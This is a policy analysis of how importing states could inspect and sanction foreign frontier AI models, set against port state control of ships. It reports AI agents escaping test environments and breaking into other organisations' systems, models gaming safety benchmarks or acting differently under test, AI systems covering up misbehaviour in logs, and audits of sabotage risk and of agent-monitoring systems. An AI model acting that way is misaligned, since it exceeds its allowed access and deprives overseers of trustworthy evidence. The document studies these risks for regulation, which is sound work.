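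A developer in El Salvador that offers a model to French customers therefore has much the same duties as one in Paris. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested for licensing.

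*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the European Commission. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

The representative gives the Commission a point of contact but few assets to seize. A port can hold a ship until its owner pays, but a developer with no money or staff in Europe could ignore a fine. The Commission would then have to rely on keeping the developer's products out of Europe.

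South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires large foreign firms to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to deter a frontier developer.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different test for Britain. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. British regulators would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where they could, but keep the power to step in during an emergency. Port inspectors similarly accept a ship's certificates unless they have clear grounds to doubt them. A test based on effects could also reach a developer that sells nothing in Britain,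 although the government would have no market access to take away.

### From a request for papers to a ban

Four articles of the AI Act set out what the European Commission can do to a developer of general-purpose models. The table follows the official text on the Commission's pages *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
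| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Request changes, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

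As in a port, officials normally start with the documents and examine the model itself if the documents aren't enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedures, then allows them to request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what they test.

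Article 93 only allows the Commission to make requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. It can also fine a developer for withholding access to a model or for giving incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

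The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which could slow it down. The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model doesn't mention an evaluation, but a developer would probably argue that such a severe step can't be "necessary and appropriate" without one.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. This is probably the Act's closest equivalent to detaining a ship. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

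The Commission can also settle with a developer that offers to reduce a systemic risk, by making the promise binding and closing the matter. Ports similarly let a damaged ship sail to a repair yard on conditions. If the developer breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by refusing service to European customers. Withdrawal is much less effective for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

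### What the Commission has done so far

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which acts as EU representative for AI developers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

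*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, mainly those that weren't already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

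The first serious cases concern these two companies, whose AI agents got out of test environments in the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

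On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its questions included whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission had asked many questions but hadn't announced a fine or restricted a model.

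That is slow compared with a port, where inspectors can board a ship and detain it on the same day, though not for a regulator with a new law. Staffing may be part of the reason, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Companies that build products on other firms' models can give the unit some help by reporting a developer through a European Commission complaints channel, just as crews and pilots give tips to port inspectors.

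### Does the law cover a model still in testing?

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2 also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An agent's escape from a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well.

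*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who describes the EU's AI Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a product goes on sale. On this view, the Commission has no authority over a private test in California, just as a port inspector has none over a ship that never leaves the builder's yard.

The Commission replies that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Act gives this reading some support. The Commission's guidance explains that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be long before the model goes on sale. It would be odd to require notice of a model that the law didn't yet cover. The exemption also wouldn't help a company much if it was testing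 a model already on the European market.

The Commission may have an easier route than proving that the break-ins themselves were illegal. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A failure to report might be simpler still to prove. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file a required report on a separate incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Port states do much the same when they prosecute a captain for a false oil record book instead of for the dumping itself. However, the Commission had no power to fine anyone until August, so OpenAI could object to a fine for earlier conduct.

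Even a win for the Commission might not change the next test much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin whom Soares interviewed, points out that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem.

### Services that governments have blocked

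Governments had excluded foreign AI services well before the Commission got its powers, mostly under laws that don't mention AI.

| State and service | Start | Main ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 2023 | Privacy | OpenAI cut off Italian users, made changes and returned after four weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek | January 2025 | Privacy | The developer said EU law didn't apply to it |
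| South Korea, DeepSeek | February 2025 | Privacy | New downloads stopped for ten weeks, until the developer made changes |
| Taiwan and Australia, DeepSeek | Early 2025 | Security | Both barred it from government use only |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok | January 2026 | Harmful output | All three restored access within about three weeks, after promises of safeguards |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. It did not examine whether ChatGPT could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data.

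DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. When the Garante asked what data it collected, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so an Italian company could still run it on its own computers. Doing so would solve the privacy problem, because the data would no longer go to China, but it would not help if the model itself were dangerous.

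South Korea got further with DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator found that the company had sent user data to other companies without users' consent, and downloads resumed in April 2025 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Government device bans like those in Taiwan and Australia do not require the developer to change anything. They are more like a navy refusing to charter a foreign ship than a port refusing it entry, because they restrict only the government's own use.

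The Grok cases are the clearest examples of governments enforcing a safety rule. People were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Three governments blocked access until the company promised to deal with the fault, which is similar to detaining a ship. None of the three is among the largest AI markets. But regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also pressing xAI at the time, so the blocks alone don't explain its promise.

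China's system applies before a product goes on sale. Since August 2023, companies offering the public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Official guidance published that year told companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum pass rate of 90%. The questions cover discrimination and privacy, as well as political content that the government wants to suppress. The authorities can also block foreign services that don't comply with the rules. China has therefore shown that a large state can make market access depend on tests, though its tests serve mainly to control what its citizens read.

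### Products that firms held back

Developers sometimes keep products out of a market before anyone orders them to. Google offered its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU, where it launched two months later after talks with Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta did not offer companies and individuals based in the EU the versions of its Llama models that can process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules.

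These decisions concerned privacy and competition more than dangerous capabilities, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays that may have other causes. Google changed its product to enter the market. Meta instead excluded the EU from its licence, much as a shipowner avoids a strict port, which kept the models from most European firms without changing them for anyone else.

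European customers can also lose access to a model because of a decision in the host state. Cornelißen gives the example of the US blocking Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### What trade law allows

Most people use AI as an online service, so the most relevant WTO treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services, though the WTO's agreement on goods covers robots, phones and other products that contain AI. Under the services agreement, a state owes foreign companies market access and equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed. Many states listed computer services in the 1990s, and a developer's government would probably argue that these include AI.

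A ban can break such a promise even if it doesn't mention foreigners. Antigua, a Caribbean state with many online betting companies, complained to the WTO about American laws against remote gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban on supplying bets online was like a quota of zero. The United States could defend its ban as necessary to protect public morals and public order, but it hadn't shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking online bets on horse races.

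Both agreements have general exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health. The services agreement also has exceptions for measures necessary to maintain public order, or to enforce privacy and safety laws that otherwise comply with the agreement. A state that relies on an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the measure as a disguised restriction on trade. If Japan blocked a Chinese model because it gave instructions for making a pathogen, Japan would have a strong defence, but that defence would fail if it let a Japanese model with the same fault stay on sale.

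The security exceptions are broader in that they let a state do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. But they apply only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. The United States insists that each state decides this for itself, but in 2022 panels rejected that argument and its security defence of tariffs on steel. Ordinary commercial rivalry over AI would probably not count as an emergency, though the risk of a catastrophic attack might. Banning an AI product from government devices needs less justification, because the main duties in the services agreement don't cover government purchasing.

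### Objecting to how a model was made

Rules for AI can cover what a model does, such as giving out dangerous instructions, or how developers make it, such as whether they test it during training and protect its weights from theft. Trade lawyers long doubted that states could restrict imports because of how a product was made, and a dispute over shrimp did the most to change this view.

The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state could in principle restrict imports because of how foreigners caught the shrimp. But it ruled against the ban because American officials had demanded essentially the same programme from every country, negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught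 with turtle-safe nets. The United States then accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate an agreement with the Asian countries that had complained. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

This is awkward for the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues propose, because it would also shut out safe products from states without a certificate. Members could defend the scheme better if they accepted different regulatory systems that achieve similar results and gave developers in uncertified states a way to prove their own models were safe. The AI Act avoids most of this difficulty by imposing the same duties on developers from every country.

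Safety rules for training may also be easier to defend than the turtle rule, because what a developer leaves out of the training data can affect the model's answers to users, whereas a turtle-safe net doesn't change the shrimp. The copyright duty is harder to defend on these grounds, since a model trained on pirated books may be no more dangerous than any other.

Newer trade agreements also limit inspections. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members to demand a program's source code as a condition of import, although regulators may still see it in a specific investigation. A similar clause would allow a state to examine one suspect model but might prevent it from demanding the code of every model at the border.

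Trade law is also hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing. The United States kept its restrictions even after Antigua won its case.

### No agreed standard to enforce

A Dutch inspector who checks a ship against MARPOL is applying a standard that most shipping nations have accepted. Using a widely accepted standard helps in a trade dispute as well as in diplomacy. Under WTO rules for goods, a safety regulation based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

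No AI treaty sets a comparable standard. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention contains general principles about human rights, democracy and the rule of law but no tests that a frontier model must pass, so an inspector couldn't use it to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

Many states would struggle to apply such a standard even if they had one. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had better institutional preparation than capacity for technical evaluation or compliance checks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They call for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. Importing states would need such evidence before they could rely on each other's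 results, as ports do.

For now, the best candidate for an international standard is the EU's code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Most developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed it. But the code interprets a European law, and other governments haven't agreed to be bound by it. If the Commission excluded an American model for falling short of the code, it would look more like the US imposing its own double-hull rule on tankers than like a port enforcing an international treaty such as MARPOL.

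## Can an importing state tell whether a foreign AI system complies?

Even if governments agreed on a safety standard for AI, an importing state would still have to find out whether a foreign model met it. The state could test domestically whether the model's answers to users follow the rules. It would need help from the developer or the host state to check how the developer trained the model, protects it or uses it internally.

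### What makes a ship easy to check

A frontier model normally has none of the features that help a port inspect and hold a ship. An inspector can board a ship in port, start its fire pump and open its lockers. The ship has an IMO number that never changes and certificates that show the inspector where to start looking, and it can't leave while the port holds it.

The model usually runs on servers abroad, so the importing state can reach it only over the internet. A regulator in Tokyo can send an American model thousands of test questions at any hour, while a port inspector has to wait for a ship to arrive. But the regulator sees only the model's answers and can't examine the system itself, as an inspector can by boarding a ship.

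A product name doesn't identify an AI model as reliably as an IMO number identifies a ship, because the developer can replace the model behind the name overnight. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a service passing on customers' questions could secretly swap the developer's model for another to save money, and that the answers alone wouldn't reliably reveal the switch. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of AI chips with unique ID numbers. That would help governments keep track of who owns the hardware, but a chip's number doesn't show which model is running on it.

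A ship's certificate states that a surveyor has checked particular equipment against a particular rule. AI developers publish long safety documents, but according to Cotra's essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

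A developer can keep changing a model after an importing state suspends it, so a repair may take hours instead of days. But a clean test result goes out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

Open-weight models are much easier to check. Without the developer's consent, a regulator can download the file, calculate a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered it, and test the model on its own computers for as long as it likes. The models that METR (2025) tested included Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If a company offers its customers an altered copy, the fingerprint won't match and the regulator has to test that copy separately.

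### Rules about a model's behaviour

A state might forbid models to explain how to make a pathogen or to produce sexual images of real people. Anyone with an account can test whether a model follows rules like these, and people needed no special access to discover that Grok was producing such images. Evaluators can sometimes test a model before its release, as METR did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

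Rare faults take many tests to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a regulator that makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of missing the fault. It would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. Software makes that many attempts inexpensive, but criminals can automate their attempts too, and they may find a wording that the regulator never thought of.

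Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Developers may contribute to this unintentionally, because it is hard to tell, as Cotra notes, whether training has taught a model to game the safety benchmarks. A dishonest developer could recognise the regulator's account and send its questions to a safer model. The regulator can make this harder by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and keeping its best questions secret.

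### Rules about training and security

Other rules might require a developer to keep certain biological data out of training, or to protect a model's weights from theft. A regulator can learn little about either from the model's answers, so it needs to see the developer's documents or visit the developer.

Public documents often leave out details. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Anthropic no points on a question about the five largest sources of user data in its training. The company's document for Claude 4 mentioned data from users who had opted in, but didn't break it down by source.

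Reviewers who see private documents can do better. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. It gave the evaluators both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (March 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in a later sabotage report. METR (May 2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a staff survey whose sample and questions made it weak evidence.

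Such reviews can expose a weak argument, but a reviewer who depends on the developer's own documents may not notice a false figure. Visits can uncover problems that the developer doesn't know about. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar findings from a comparable three-week exercise at OpenAI.

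A developer that lets inspectors in has to trust their security as well as their discretion, because inspectors also become targets for attackers. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Rules about use before release

An importing state has the least evidence of compliance when a rule covers what a developer does with a model before releasing it. Nobody in the importing state can use the model yet, and the government may not know it exists. But the developer's staff may already be relying on it for research, and the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 began in the companies' own tests.

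METR has had some access to models at this stage. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that use them, and its staff could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

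### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next big assessment examined a single company in more depth, but much less of the evidence became public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is more than half a year of work for one person, compared with a day or two for a ship inspection.

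METR saw training data, forecasts and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't try those models itself and hadn't asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR could point out where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement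 more than they ideally should.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what a foreign government could miss by reading only the public version. In that version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its best estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher, Brinsa reports. METR read both versions and agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

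A port inspector can check whether a fire pump works by switching it on, but AI's effect on the pace of research is harder to measure. Even with full access, METR couldn't determine precisely how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times or of three times, and its estimates from benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If a treaty had required developers to notify governments once AI had doubled the pace of their research, METR couldn't have said for certain, even after eleven weeks inside the company, whether Anthropic had reached that point.

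An importing state could ask for the unredacted assessment in confidence. Anthropic said it was worried about rival developers, so it might agree to show a regulator the full text. But a foreign government may want to help its own AI companies, and any extra reader increases the risk of a leak. The host state is better placed to insist. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, but a foreign parliament would find it hard to enforce such an order against a company in California.

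### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could partly make up for the model's absence. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare have built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. It works in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. When the model answers a question, the developer's computers also produce a proof that those weights generated the answer.
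3. The customer or regulator checks the proof with separate software.

A regulator could test a model under one commitment and then check that customers' answers come with proofs for the same commitment. If the developer changed the model, the proofs would no longer match, and the regulator would know to test again.

FlashProve still needs far too much computing to use on every answer. According to Pogorelec, it takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check.

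Spot checks would take much less computing. If a regulator could demand proof for one answer in 1,000, picked after the developer had sent it, the extra computing would be about 7%. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would give the regulator a 95% chance of catching it.

The prototype isn't ready for that yet. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and warns that its paper, its formal proofs and the code that runs may not match in every detail. Some AI chips can already sign a record of the software loaded on them with far less overhead, but the regulator has to trust the chip's maker. Both methods only identify the model, so somebody still has to find out whether it is safe.

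### Keeping logs

A proof attached to an answer does not show what a developer does with its models internally. Audit logs could help by recording which commands an AI agent ran and who changed its permissions. Developers already keep logs for their own purposes, so the technology is mature, but regulators have no widely accepted standard for what the logs should contain.

Logs, like a ship's oil record book, are kept by people who may have something to hide. A developer could send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal any later change but not an entry that was false from the start. AI agents might tamper with the logs too. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security.

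### Who pays the auditor?

A state without enough experts could rely on private auditors, much as flag states rely on recognised organisations. Developers have begun to accept outside auditors, at least on their own terms. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic has since given six METR employees workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

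| | Recognised organisation | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The shipowner, from those the flag state has authorised | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The shipowner | METR's own funders, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| What it checks against | Written technical rules | Methods that METR chooses |
| What it can do | Issue or refuse certificates in the flag state's name | Publish its conclusions, after redactions |
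| What happens if it misses faults | Ports lower its rating, and its customers may face more inspections | Its reputation suffers |

Unlike a classification society, METR therefore doesn't risk losing fees by being strict. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

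Anthropic's power to end the arrangement matters most for an importing state. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's critical review in May suggests that this incentive hasn't silenced METR, but an importing state can't count on every auditor to be as frank, especially one that hopes to sell the developer other services.

Ports avoid most of this problem because shipowners don't choose who inspects their ships. An AI regulator could likewise appoint the auditors, charge developers for the audits and legally require them to give the auditors access. It would first have to accredit the auditors, which requires agreed methods for judging their work. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Accreditation could probably start with narrower tasks,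 such as checking that a developer protects its model weights from theft, because security auditors already have established standards to work from.

### Sharing results between regulators

Regulators could also divide up the work and use each other's results, as ports do. In one respect this should work better for AI, because a ship's pump can break between Rotterdam and Singapore, but a fault found in a model in one place is also present in the other if both use the same model. Regulators would need to confirm that the model was the same, and the proofs could also be used for that.

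AI regulators so far have no shared system comparable to THETIS, the Paris MoU's database. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found especially clear gaps in how countries exchange information about AI risks. Evaluators already carry some expertise between governments. METR says on its website that it gives technical help to the European AI Office and is partnering with the AI Security Institute in Britain. Regulators could begin by sharing only a model's fingerprint and the verdict, which would protect most commercial secrets. But if they accepted each other's clean results, developers might take their models to the most lenient regulator first.

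### Choosing whom to inspect

The Paris MoU scores ships by risk because its members can't inspect every ship on every visit. There are only a few dozen frontier AI developers, so a group of regulators could examine all of them every year without needing a formula to decide which to skip.

Flag ratings would be hard to copy for AI. If a country had four developers and regulators inspected each one twice a year, they would have 24 inspections after three years, too few to rate the country under the Paris MoU's rules. Regulators would also struggle to work out which features of a developer predict accidents, which is already hard to do for ships.

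The rules on when and how thoroughly to inspect would be more useful. A regulator could inspect a developer at once after an AI agent escaped from a test or an employee reported a cover-up, as ports do after a ship runs aground. A major update to a model could also bring the next inspection forward. As with the risk points for tankers, regulators could go by the damage a model might do and inspect the most capable models most thoroughly, without estimating which developer was most likely to fail. They could also check whether each developer had fixed the faults from its last inspection.

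Points would make more sense for businesses that build products on these models or offer altered versions of open-weight ones. Regulators couldn't examine every such business closely, and they would carry out enough inspections to calculate meaningful failure rates. They could then inspect a hospital service early if it runs an altered model from a developer with a poor record, and leave a shop's chatbot until later if it uses a recently tested model.

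## Would losing a market be enough to change what a developer does?

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule when obeying costs less than it can expect to lose by cheating:

cost of complying < chance of being caught × revenue then lost

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that complying costs a developer 5% of its revenue, that 20% of its revenue comes from markets that enforce the rule, and that regulators have a 50% chance of catching a violation. If a developer that is caught loses those markets, cheating costs it 10% of revenue on average, so it does better to comply.

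But a ban rarely stops every sale, because some customers will buy through a reseller in another country. If half of the lost sales continue that way, the expected loss falls to 5%, the same as the cost of complying, and the developer no longer has a financial reason to comply. If more states join and the strict markets bring in 40% of revenue, the expected loss rises back to 10%, even with the resellers.

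| Revenue from strict markets | Lost sales that continue through resellers | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Complies at a cost of 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 1 in 2 | 10% | Yes |
| 20% | Half | 1 in 2 | 5% | Could go either way |
| 40% | Half | 1 in 2 | 10% | Yes |
| 20% | None | 1 in 5 | 4% | No |

A developer can also openly refuse to comply and give up the strict markets. That would be a bad choice if those markets brought in 20% of its revenue, but it would be cheaper than complying if they brought in 4%.

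Instead of changing its model everywhere or losing the strict markets, a developer may do better to sell a compliant version in those markets and the old version everywhere else. A developer can add a filter for French users only, whereas a tanker owner couldn't fit a double hull for only some ports. Rules about a model's answers may therefore change little outside the states that enforce them. Rules about how a developer trains a model or protects its weights are harder to satisfy for one market at a time.

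The cost of complying also depends on the developer's size. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* notes that large firms can pay lawyers to handle dozens of national regimes, while small ones often can't. It proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train and test their models, as a condition of market access. If many states accepted the same record, each additional state would add to the revenue at stake without adding much to the cost of complying.

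### Where developers' revenue comes from

Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to a Chinese news item on its stock market filing, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Its total revenue that year was $4.6 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026), so foreign customers brought in roughly $1.5 billion.

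If every importing state enforced the rule, a third of the developer's revenue would be at stake. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would be about 17% of revenue, or 8% if half the sales continued through resellers. Either loss would justify spending 5% of revenue on compliance. But if only a single market that brought in 9% of revenue enforced the rule, the expected loss would be 4.5% even without resellers, which is too little to justify that spending.

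MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer, depends more on foreign customers. It earned $70.8 million, or 60.8% of its revenue, outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. A year earlier the share was about 72%. Its sales at home are growing faster than its sales abroad, so the threat of losing foreign markets may weaken over time.

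A developer shut out of a market loses less than its revenue there, because it no longer pays to serve those customers. MiniMax's gross margin was 17.9%. If that margin was the same in every market, its foreign sales earned a gross profit of about $13 million, before research and other overheads. It spent $297 million on research and development in the same six months, so a safety rule that added 5% to that budget would have cost more than the entire gross profit from foreign sales. But MiniMax's investors are paying for future sales, which a ban would also reduce.

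Anthropic has less room to cut its costs if it loses customers. It has committed to $895.4 billion of computing purchases and leases, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The owner of a detained ship likewise keeps paying wages and loans while the ship earns nothing. Anthropic could use the spare computers for research, but that wouldn't bring in money to pay for them.

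Resellers can help regulators as well as hinder them. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which have staff and assets in most large markets. A government that can't collect a fine from a developer can order these partners to stop selling the developer's models. Unofficial sales are harder to stop. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Probably only some of that came from resale, but a developer can evidently earn a good deal from customers its rules prohibit.

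### Models that anyone can copy

On 31 July 2026 MiniMax released H3, an open-weight model that makes videos. Within a month people had downloaded it more than 24 million times and published over 300 altered versions, according to company publicity published by 财经网 (*MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍*, 2026). If a state had banned MiniMax that September, it could have blocked the company's website but not recalled the copies.

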